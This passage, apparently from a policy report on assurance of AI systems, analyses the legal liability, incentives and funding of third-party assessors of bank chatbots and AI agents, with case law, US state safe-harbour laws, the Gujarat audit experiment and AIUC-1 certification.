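The assessor has a contract with the supplier, so the bank has to find another basis for a claim. Courts have been wary of providing one since *Ultramares v. Touche*, a New York case from 1931. The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. had audited a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., and supplied 32 certified copies of a balance sheet that showed a healthy company when Stern was insolvent. Ultramares, which had lent Stern money after seeing the balance sheet, sued the accountants.

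Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the accountants did not owe Ultramares a duty to be careful, but could be liable to it for fraud. He feared that a careless slip could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He added that a jury could infer fraud from negligence gross enough to suggest that the accountants had no genuine belief in what they certified. An assessor that signed pre-written conclusions without testing anything might therefore be liable even under this rule.

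Many American courts now follow a more generous rule from section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the common law. Someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business can be liable for the financial losses of people who justifiably relied on it. But the rule protects only a limited group of people, those the supplier meant to guide or knew the client would pass the information to, and only in the kind of transaction the supplier had in mind.

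If a chatbot supplier told its assessor that this bank wanted a report before signing a contract, the bank would have a plausible claim under section 552. The claim would be weaker if the supplier had asked for a report to put on its website. The customer who lost £900 would probably have no claim, because she had never heard of the report and so could not have relied on it. English courts are also cautious. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who used its published accounts to decide whether to buy shares. Physical injury can change the result, as it did when French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable to women with PIP implants.

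*How the Threat of Holding Credit Rating Agencies Liable* (De Bruyne, 2015) cites the Australian case *Bathurst*, in which a court held for the first time that a rating agency could owe a duty of care to investors it had no contract with. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2014.

Assessors can limit these duties in the report itself. Since 2003, many British auditors have used wording recommended by the ICAEW: "we do not accept or assume responsibility to anyone other than the company" and its members as a body. Accountants restrict SOC 2 reports to named kinds of reader. These limits are understandable, but the supplier buys the report to show to customers, and the report may state that those customers rely on it at their own risk.

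A bank that wants more protection can ask for a reliance letter, in which the assessor agrees to be responsible to the bank as well, usually up to a stated sum. The assessor will probably charge for this and may ask to do more testing. If the assessor refuses, the bank could learn something about how far the assessor trusts its own work.

### Claims that a contract cannot cap

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it, so a vendor can still face claims from people outside the contract. This happened in *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

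American employment law mainly governs employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024 a federal judge in California agreed that it was not an employment agency, but let the case continue on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley had alleged that the employers handed the traditional task of rejecting candidates over to the software. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action for age discrimination. Workday denies the allegations, and neither ruling decided whether its software discriminates.

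If the agency theory survives, a vendor whose software makes decisions for its customers will risk losing more than its contract fees, which would give it more reason to want a bias audit that finds problems. The theory probably wouldn't apply to the auditor, because the employers delegated nothing to it.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

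The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker is liable for damage caused by a defect even if nobody was careless, and cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. A court can presume that a product was defective if the maker withholds relevant evidence or has broken mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.

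But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, not purely financial loss. A German customer who lost €900 because a chatbot gave the wrong deadline would still have to rely on national law. Most claims against assessors would also depend on national law, since the directive is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A certificate doesn't protect a manufacturer under the directive if the product is defective.

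### When rating agencies refused to be named

The United States tried in 2010 to make rating agencies as accountable as auditors. A company that sells securities to the public must first file a registration statement describing them. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over serious misstatements in it. Experts who have agreed to be named in the statement are liable for the parts they wrote, unless they can prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds for believing what they wrote.

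Rule 436(g) exempted recognised rating agencies from liability as experts until Congress repealed the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act, effective 22 July 2010. Chapman and Cutler's *Repeal of Rule 436(g)* (2013) explains that an issuer then needed an agency's consent to include its rating in a registration statement, and that an agency that consented exposed itself to this liability.

The rating agencies would not consent to the use of their ratings in public offering documents. S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS withdrew theirs, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. This derailed a $1.08 billion sale of securities backed by car loans, planned by Ford's finance arm, Ford Motor Credit. A separate rule required sellers to disclose any rating that such a sale depended on, so Ford and every other company in its position had to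 disclose a rating that no agency would let them include. The public market for asset-backed securities froze on 22 July (Hamilton, 2011).

The SEC's staff relented the same day and issued a no-action letter, a promise not to pursue a particular breach. It let Ford leave the ratings out for six months, and Ford revived its sale. The SEC's *Response of the Office of Chief Counsel* (2010) renewed this relief on 23 November, and Orrick's *SEC Extends Ford Motor Credit “No Action” Letter* notes that the extension had no end date. An industry representative told Asset Securitization Report that without the extension the whole public securitisation market would have closed in late January.

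The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected that the SEC was undermining a reform that Congress had intended to make rating agencies liable. According to Hamilton, it also pointed out that the SEC had other options, such as recognising new agencies that would accept liability. More than 11 years later, Americans for Financial Reform was still asking the SEC to withdraw the relief, in its *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022). Bill Harrington of the Croatan Institute, a nonprofit, told the SEC that the Ford Motor Credit letter had shielded agencies since July 2010 from "ALL accountability" for many, if not most, of their ratings of asset-backed securities.

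Governments could still pursue rating agencies under other laws. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings of mortgage securities before the financial crisis. Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million in a similar settlement in 2017. S&P also paid $77 million in 2015 to settle claims by the SEC and two states about its ratings of commercial mortgage securities, some of them from 2011. It took government action to obtain these settlements, and the money came years after investors had relied on the ratings.

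The agencies' refusal may have been sensible. Suppose an agency earned $500,000 for rating Ford's securities and thought there was a 0.5% chance of having to cover a loss of a tenth of their value. Its expected liability would be $540,000, more than its fee. Even a careful agency might have feared that a court would judge its forecast with hindsight. The refusal was so powerful because issuers could not sell without a rating, and all the big agencies refused together.

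A regulator that required banks to obtain a signed opinion on every chatbot could end up in the SEC's position. If the few assessors able to do the work refused to accept liability, the regulator would have to stop the launches or drop the requirement. It would be in a stronger position if it first found assessors willing to sign, perhaps with their liability capped well above their fee, or decided what other evidence it would accept.

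### Whether liability makes assessors more careful

De Bruyne reviews proposals for public rating agencies, changing who pays for ratings, and performance-based rewards, finds none of them convincing, and concludes that the threat of lawsuits is the best way to get accurate ratings. The argument is that an assessor that has to pay for the losses it could have prevented will spend money on preventing them, regardless of who chose it or pays its fee.

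Some evidence supports him. Huang, Wang and Kraft found that S&P became better at spotting accounting fraud after American law made agencies easier to sue and punish. But in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that agencies responded to the same law by lowering their corporate bond ratings and giving more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative. The two findings are compatible, because an agency that fears being sued for optimism will issue more warnings, and some of the extra ones will be right.

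AI assessors can also protect themselves by testing less or reporting their findings vaguely. An assessor that might have tested the bank's whole chatbot could agree to test only for data leaks. It could also write "we identified opportunities to strengthen response accuracy" instead of "the chatbot gave a wrong deadline in four of 1,000 conversations," because nobody can later prove the vaguer statement false. Liability for misstatements thus discourages the specific findings that buyers need most. A contract can counter this by listing the tests and the numbers that the report must contain.

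Liability is also a weak deterrent for assessors with little to lose. A start-up with £200,000 can't lose more than that, so a £3.6 million claim deters it no more than a £200,000 one. A large accountancy firm has much more to lose and may decline the work. Unlimited liability could therefore drive out the assessors best able to pay and leave the work to those that a large claim would bankrupt, unless the law also required insurance.

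These problems are reasons to limit an assessor's liability rather than eliminate it. If an assessor failed to do the tests it promised, it could be liable to readers it had agreed to in advance, up to a multiple of its fee. It would not have to guarantee that the chatbot never makes a mistake. The bank's customers would have no claim against the assessor, but they have one against the bank, which would have a stronger reason to choose a careful assessor.

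### Certificates as a legal defence

A certificate can expose the assessor to a lawsuit, but it can also protect the company that bought it. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a certificate is some evidence that it did. A safe harbour goes further by reducing or removing liability for those who meet a stated standard. The strongest kind defeats the claim entirely. A weaker kind creates a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court assumes the company took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise.

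American states have tried most of these options. Several refer to the AI risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What the company must do | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, chapter 552 | In force since January 2026 | Discover its own violation, for example by testing | No liability under this law |
| California, SB 813 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Have an audit to a standard identified by the state | Evidence, but not conclusive |
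| Connecticut pilot | Enacted; due to start in July 2027 | Obtain verification from an approved organisation | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Repealed before it took effect | Run a programme based on NIST's framework | A way to show reasonable care |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Comply with the law's own duties | No defence under other laws |
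| Illinois, SB 3444 | Proposed in 2026 | Publish safety documents and avoid intentional or reckless harm | No liability for critical harms |

The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) gives every defendant a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, with or without a certificate. A defendant also escapes liability if it discovers its violation through red-team testing, feedback from others or state guidelines. Discovery through an internal review counts too if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or a similar one. As worded, this last provision requires the defendant to discover the violation, although Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, summarises it as protecting anyone who complies with the framework.

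On the law firm's reading, a company could adopt the framework on paper, stop looking for problems and still be protected. On the narrower reading, it has to find the problem, so the law rewards testing. That usefully counters the usual incentive not to test, which exists because a company that looks for faults creates evidence against itself. The clause doesn't require the company to fix what it finds, though the state attorney general must separately give violators 60 days to do so before suing. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the safe harbour doesn't affect a negligence claim by someone who lost money.

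California's law began as a much stronger bill. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described the original proposal, backed by the nonprofit Fathom, in which companies would volunteer for certification to a heightened standard of care in return for some protection from lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described the March 2025 draft as giving "civil immunity" for harms caused by certified AI. The next draft replaced this complete defence with a rebuttable presumption, and later drafts dropped the presumption too.

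The version of SB 813 that the governor signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, not to its result. A company with a bad audit might therefore cite it as evidence of care, and the injured person could respond by showing the jury what the auditor found. Audits are voluntary, and the responsible state agency has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for the organisations that will carry them out.

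The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) set narrower conditions. A company may use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for the risk the verifier checked. It can't use the verification against the state. It loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. A later act replaced these provisions with ones that legislative staff describe as "substantially similar" (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A bank whose chatbot cost customers money but injured nobody probably couldn't use its verification as evidence if they sued.

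Colorado abandoned safe harbours. Its 2024 act let deployers demonstrate reasonable care through a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law. Complying with the duties in the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, does not excuse a breach of any other law.

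The new Colorado law also restricts liability shifting by contract. When an automated decision leads to unlawful discrimination, courts must divide the fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use an indemnity to make the other pay its share. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* contrasts this with the old act's joint and several liability, under which a victim could collect full damages from either company. Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000 and the court puts 40% of the fault on a developer that has gone bankrupt. Under joint and several liability the deployer pays the full $100,000, but if each company pays only its share, the applicant gets $60,000. The new rule is fairer to a careful deployer but moves the risk of bankruptcy to the victim.

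The weakest bargain for the public was proposed in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) summarises a bill, backed by OpenAI, that would have freed developers of the most advanced models from liability for critical harms if they published safety documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Experts told Fortune (2026) that this was a "very low" bar and that the bill was unlikely to pass. Illinois has since enacted a different law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

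### When a safe harbour rewards real care

Fathom argues that companies have a reason to volunteer for verification if a certificate would help them in court. This is true, but whether they also have a reason to be careful depends on how hard the certificate is to get.

Suppose a company's chatbot causes £1 million of harm a year on average, and spending £300,000 a year on precautions would reduce this to £400,000. Courts make the company pay for 60% of the harm. An assessment costs £40,000, and a pass removes all liability. The careful assessor from the earlier example passes 95% of adequate systems and 20% of inadequate ones, while the lenient assessor passes 99% of adequate systems and 95% of inadequate ones. The table shows the company's expected yearly cost, assuming its system is adequate only if it takes the precautions.

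| | Without precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | £600,000 | £540,000 |
| Safe harbour, careful assessor | £520,000 | £352,000 |
| Safe harbour, lenient assessor | £70,000 | £342,400 |

With the careful assessor, taking precautions saves the company £168,000 a year under the safe harbour, compared with £60,000 under ordinary liability. With the lenient assessor, the company is far better off buying the certificate and doing nothing else. If it can choose its assessor, it will choose the lenient one.

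Even when the assessor is careful, the safe harbour cuts the victims' expected compensation from £240,000 to £12,000 a year, while the chatbot still causes £400,000 of harm a year. A legislature could avoid this by protecting certified companies from fines or punitive damages while leaving them liable for the victims' actual losses.

A smaller legal benefit does less damage when the assessor is lenient. If a pass reduced liability by only a tenth, taking precautions would still be cheaper than skipping them with either assessor. But a company that took precautions would pay a £40,000 fee to save at most £24,000 in expected liability, so it would not buy the assessment unless customers wanted it. California may face this problem, because its law gives companies little reason to seek an audit, even a good one.

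## Changing who selects and pays the assessor

A safe harbour rewards carelessness when a company can choose a lenient assessor. In a 2009 experiment, the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped some factories from choosing their own assessors. The experiment remains the strongest evidence on how to reform assessments paid for by the company being assessed.

### The Gujarat experiment

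A 1996 court order requires plants in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant traditionally hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict, since a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report.

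*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At the prices plants paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator expected the reports to be unreliable and gave them only a cursory review.

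The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them moved to a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
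4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously low reading. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%.

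Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the new system. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' reports with the colleges' rechecks, which covered far fewer readings, the difference between the two systems was about as large, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

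About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. For one measure of organic waste, plants whose waste water received no further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30, so a plant could cut its pollution substantially and still exceed the limit.

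Duflo and colleagues tested the four measures as a single package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, though two results are suggestive. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but this is a before-and-after comparison and something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors in the old system also reported more accurately if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their plants, which suggests that the prospect of a recheck mattered on its own.

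The measures are likely to work best together. An auditor with a flat fee and no rechecks could keep the money and invent the readings, or take a bribe from the plant. With rechecks alone, plants would still hire their auditors, so auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

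In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors to plants. The plants again pay for their own audits, but the price is fixed and they cannot choose the auditor. J-PAL gives no figures on whether audits across the state have been as accurate as those in the experiment, where auditors' work was also rechecked and they were paid for accuracy.

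The reform also had unusual support. 3ie, which helped fund the research, attributes this to court supervision of pollution, active citizens, and broad agreement, even among the industry and the auditors, that the old audits had failed. AI suppliers that win contracts with their current certificates have less reason to want a change.

### What a second assessor could recheck

Two technicians who sample the same waste pipe ten days apart should get similar readings. A few AI assessments are repeatable in the same way. If one assessor found errors in 1% of 1,000 conversations with the bank's chatbot and a second found errors in 3% of another 1,000, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the first assessor would need to explain the difference. The comparison works only if both assessors use the same definition of an error and test the same version of the chatbot, so someone has to keep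 a copy of that version.

Many other findings have no agreed correct answer to check against. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether the supplier's complaints procedure is adequate or whether an impact ratio of 0.75 is acceptable. If assessors' pay depended on matching the rechecker's judgment, they would learn to predict what the rechecker usually concludes. An assessor who found a fault that the rechecker missed would lose money.

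Planted faults could avoid this problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an overseer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. They considered rechecks a good substitute in Gujarat, where such a test could mean deliberately polluting a river. Rahman's idea is easier to carry out with software. Someone could make a private copy of the chatbot, add ten faults, such as a wrong deadline or a prompt that reveals a customer's balance, and give it to the assessor as an ordinary job.

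An assessor that finds 90% of such faults has a 99% chance of finding at least seven of the ten, while one that finds only half has a 17% chance. A single planted test would therefore distinguish careful assessors from careless ones fairly well. It would not measure how well they find faults that nobody thought of planting, and the planted faults would need to be replaced regularly, like the attacks that a bank might plant to test its guardrail.

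Someone also has to act on better measurements. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off. Its files for 2008 to 2011 link 8,627 inspections of plants in the sample to 4,269 actions, from warning letters to disconnection. Plants presumably cleaned up because they expected accurate reports to lead to penalties. An accurate report on the chatbot would have the same effect only if the bank were willing to stop using a supplier that failed the assessment, or its regulator were willing to make it stop.

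Random assignment requires a pool of assessors who can all do the job. A country with hundreds of assurance firms could probably assemble one for bank chatbots, though a supplier might reasonably object to a firm that also advises its main rival. For the most advanced models, the pool is too small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimates that nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of such models. A lottery could also easily send the wrong specialists, since Apollo Research looks for deception and SecureBio for biological risks. A public body could instead pick a suitable team, which would still deny the developer the choice.

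### Five other sources of money

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues review alternatives to having the assessed company pay the assessor. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention because it would tie an assessor's incentives more closely to accuracy. But they don't recommend a single model because they see little evidence about how well any of them works. Several co-authors had a stake in who pays assessors, since they came from evaluation groups or a company that sells AI insurance.

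| Source of money | What the payer wants | Who bears the cost | Expertise | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry levy | Usually nothing in particular from any one result | All companies in the industry, careful or not | Steady income could train specialists | The largest companies may control how the levy is spent |
| Regulator-run pool | Accurate results, if the regulator means to act on them | Taxpayers or assessed companies | Depends on public-sector pay and hiring | Officials may not want to discover what they missed |
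| Customers paying jointly | A warning before they buy | The customers who join | They know how they use the product | Customers already using it may prefer good news |
| Philanthropy | Whatever the donors care about | Donors | Strong on the risks that interest donors | Donors may own shares in AI companies |
| Insurers | Fewer and smaller claims | Policyholders, through premiums | Grows with records of claims | The insurer may drop the risk instead of checking it |

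A levy need not be large. In an industry with sales of £10 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise £10 million, enough for 100 assessments at £100,000 each. But assessors would have as much reason to please a company as before if it could still choose its own assessor and send the bill to the fund. A flat fee would also reward assessors for doing as little work as possible, whichever body ran the fund, so their assessments would need rechecks like those in Gujarat.

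Joint payment by customers has the same free-riding problem that ended investor-paid credit ratings, since a bank that didn't pay could guess the result by watching whether the others kept the product. However, banks would gain bargaining power by joining together. A supplier can easily refuse to show its logs to one bank's assessor, but refusing 40 banks at once would be risky. Joint payment could therefore overcome the main weakness of assessors who work for the relying party, which is that they get less access to the supplier's information.

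Donors support METR's work on the most advanced models, where a single finding may matter to millions of people. Donors are much less likely to pay for checks on thousands of ordinary chatbots, and they can lose interest.

No funding source guarantees an assessor access to a developer's models. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers to see future models, which may put pressure on them to soften their findings. An assessor funded entirely by a levy would face the same pressure if the developer could deny it access the next year. It would need a right of access, set out in law or in the contract under which the developer sells its model.

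### Why an insurer might pay for good assessments

An insurer that agrees to pay for a chatbot's mistakes loses money if the assessment is too lenient. For the same reason, fire insurers supported the laboratory that became UL. Soupel (2026) writes in *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms' E&O Insurance* that commercial insurers increasingly consider how a business uses AI when they set its premium and terms.

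An insurer can also make money without learning much about each client. Suppose it covers 100 chatbot suppliers, of which 70 are careful and cost it an average of £10,000 a year each in claims, while the other 30 are careless and cost £60,000 each. If it cannot tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least £25,000 to cover the claims. The careful suppliers then pay at least £15,000 more than their own claims cost, and some will give up insurance, which raises the average cost of those who stay. An assessment that reliably identified the careful suppliers would be worth buying at £5,000 per supplier. If it cost £40,000, a careful supplier would pay £50,000 in total for claims and assessment, twice the pooled premium, so the insurer would do better to send everyone a questionnaire and charge them the same.

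A thorough assessment may be worth its cost to society but not to the insurer. Suppose an assessment costs £40,000 and leads to repairs that prevent £100,000 of harm. If only £30,000 of that harm would have turned into insurance claims, an insurer that paid for the assessment would lose £10,000, although society would gain £60,000. The bank's customer who lost £900 never made a claim, so the insurer's calculation would not have included her loss. The client might also take its improved chatbot to a cheaper insurer the following year.

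### Exclusions and new policies

An insurer can avoid the problem altogether by refusing to cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI risks. According to *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026), some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. General liability insurance is the standard policy that covers a business when outsiders claim it injured them or damaged their property.

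Insurers have reason to be cautious about covering AI. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer with a million drivers can predict its yearly claims quite well. But thousands of chatbots may run on the same language model, and one bad update could produce claims from all of them in the same week. Checking each supplier more carefully would do little to reduce that risk, because the fault would be in the model they share.

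An insurer that has excluded AI no longer gains anything from assessing it. Exclusions do give buyers clarity. Under an older policy that doesn't mention AI, the bank may find out whether it has cover only after a long dispute about a claim. If the policy excludes AI, the bank knows it has to buy separate cover or bear the loss itself. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, whether or not they approve them. They also want public buyers to require explicit AI cover from the companies that develop the most advanced models.

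Bauer reports that dedicated AI liability policies appeared during 2025 and 2026, with total limits for a single organisation in the tens of millions. One early seller was Armilla, a start-up. In 2025 it began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London insurance market for losses from chatbots and other AI tools that perform badly. Armilla assesses the model first, and the policy pays if the model later does worse than expected, so the insurer has a direct reason to measure accurately. If it recorded that a chatbot answered 97% of questions correctly when the true figure was 94%, it could have to pay for errors that the chatbot had been making all along.

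### Why a large policy may prove little

A supplier with £10 million of insurance may look more trustworthy than one with £1 million. Bauer models when that inference is sound for professional firms, such as a group of radiologists who use AI to read scans and want to show that they can still catch its mistakes. The group promises to pay if a mistake gets through. A skilled group expects to pay less often than an unskilled one, so a large promise is evidence of skill.

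Insurance weakens that evidence if the insurer takes over most of the promise without checking who is skilled, because both groups then pay much the same premium. Let *W* be the firm's own money at stake, *K* the amount the insurer can pay, *q* the chance that the insurer's audit reveals the firm's true skill, and *λ* the insurer's markup. In the model, the range of jobs for which a promise can separate skilled firms from unskilled ones is at most proportional to

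*W* + (1 + *λ*) × *q* × *K*

If the firm risks £1 million, the insurer can pay £10 million and there is no markup, the total is £11 million with a perfect audit, £6 million with an audit that works half the time, and £1 million with no audit, the same as with no insurer. Without an audit, more insurance would still mean more money for injured clients, but it would not help them choose a better firm.

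Bauer notes that the insurer does not capture the value its audit has for clients. An insurer that considers only its own profit will therefore tend to audit less than clients would want. The model is not fitted to data from real insurers, and human skill differs from chatbot quality, but the reasoning still applies to the bank. When a supplier offers proof of insurance, the bank should ask what the insurer examined before setting the premium. If the insurer examined only a questionnaire, the policy offers compensation but almost no evidence about the chatbot.

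### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, combines assessment and insurance in one business. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing code. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standard has 51 requirements. Certification comes with insurance through Lloyd's against the failures the standard addresses.

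*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited, describes the process. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's controls and helps close them. It then tests the agent for problems such as leaked data, invented answers and unsafe actions. Finally, a separate audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

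AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between the yearly audits, which is an improvement on an annual certificate. If an update introduces a fault at a random time, the next quarterly test comes a month and a half later on average, compared with six months for a yearly test.

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, gives an independent critique of the scheme in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and which agent to certify, and the standard does not define an agent. A supplier could therefore certify an agent that answers questions about opening hours and mention the certificate when selling one that moves money.

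More auditors have joined the scheme. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November. This gives companies more opportunity for assessor shopping, but AIUC's design limits what they can gain from it, because every company faces the same technical tester even if it finds an auditor who reads documents less carefully.

As the tester, AIUC has a conflict of its own, because it helps a client fix its agent and then tests the result. Schellman stresses that it only assesses and does not advise. Sensiba tells companies in its marketing that they will work with an accredited auditor to "identify gaps". That is proper, since any audit finds gaps, but the auditor would have a conflict if it also designed the repairs.

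Zeltser compares the arrangement to issuer-paid credit ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on a bad certificate because they also sell the insurance. This is a better answer than a rating agency could give, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose certifying a weak agent would bring AIUC £100,000 in fees and commission and add £300,000 to expected claims. AIUC would lose money only if it paid more than a third of those claims. If other insurers at Lloyd's carried most of the risk, AIUC could profit from the certificate while they paid most of the claims. The fees also arrive at once, while claims may take years, which matters to a young company that has to show investors it is growing.

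The accountancy firm KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for its product aIQ Capture. CFO Dive reports that the product went through more than 900 technical tests, which KPMG says found no critical or major vulnerabilities. That result cannot rule out rare failures, so a bank considering such a product would learn more from the list of tests and from any faults that AIUC found before any repairs.

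### The joint offering with the AICPA

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint certification with AIUC. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The certification combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). A SOC 2 report covers the supplier's security controls but not whether its agent can be manipulated into making an unauthorised payment, which is closer to what AIUC tests.

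If the joint product keeps the arrangements of its two parts, a licensed accountancy firm will examine the supplier's controls once a year and AIUC will test the agent every quarter. The AICPA's involvement would then bring in assessors who can lose their licences, but the supplier would still choose and pay them. The AICPA also has an interest in the product's success, since it sets the rules for SOC 2 reports and its members earn fees from them. Its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, has published warnings from accountants that promises of "fast and easy" reports threaten the credibility of this work.

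AIUC-1 differs from the Gujarat system on most of the points that made auditors there more honest.

| | Gujarat experiment | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor | A lottery | The supplier picks the auditor, and AIUC always runs the tests |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a flat rate | The supplier |
| Who checks the assessor's work | Engineering colleges, for a random fifth of readings | AIUC accredits the auditors; no outsider routinely repeats AIUC's tests |
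| What the assessor gains from accuracy | Higher pay | Fewer claims, on the share of the risk that AIUC keeps |

The third row would be the easiest to change. The quarterly tests recheck the agent, but AIUC runs them itself, so they cannot show whether AIUC's methods are too lenient. An outside laboratory could repeat a random fifth of the tests, or secretly submit an agent with planted faults for AIUC to test. The insurers at Lloyd's would be the natural customers for that service, because they may have to pay for losses caused by faults that AIUC misses.

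## Supervising and licensing the assessors

If an outside laboratory repeated a fifth of AIUC's tests, suppliers would still pay for their own assessments, but AIUC would know somebody might check its work. American law has treated the auditors of listed companies similarly since 2002. Each company pays its own auditor, while a regulator inspects the auditor's work and can bar it from auditing listed companies. Several proposals for supervising AI assessors copy parts of this system.

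### How the PCAOB supervises auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after accounting frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Until then, audit firms had mostly reviewed one another. Now a firm must register with the PCAOB before auditing a company listed in the United States. The PCAOB inspects every year the firms that have more than 100 such clients, and inspects the others at least once every three years.

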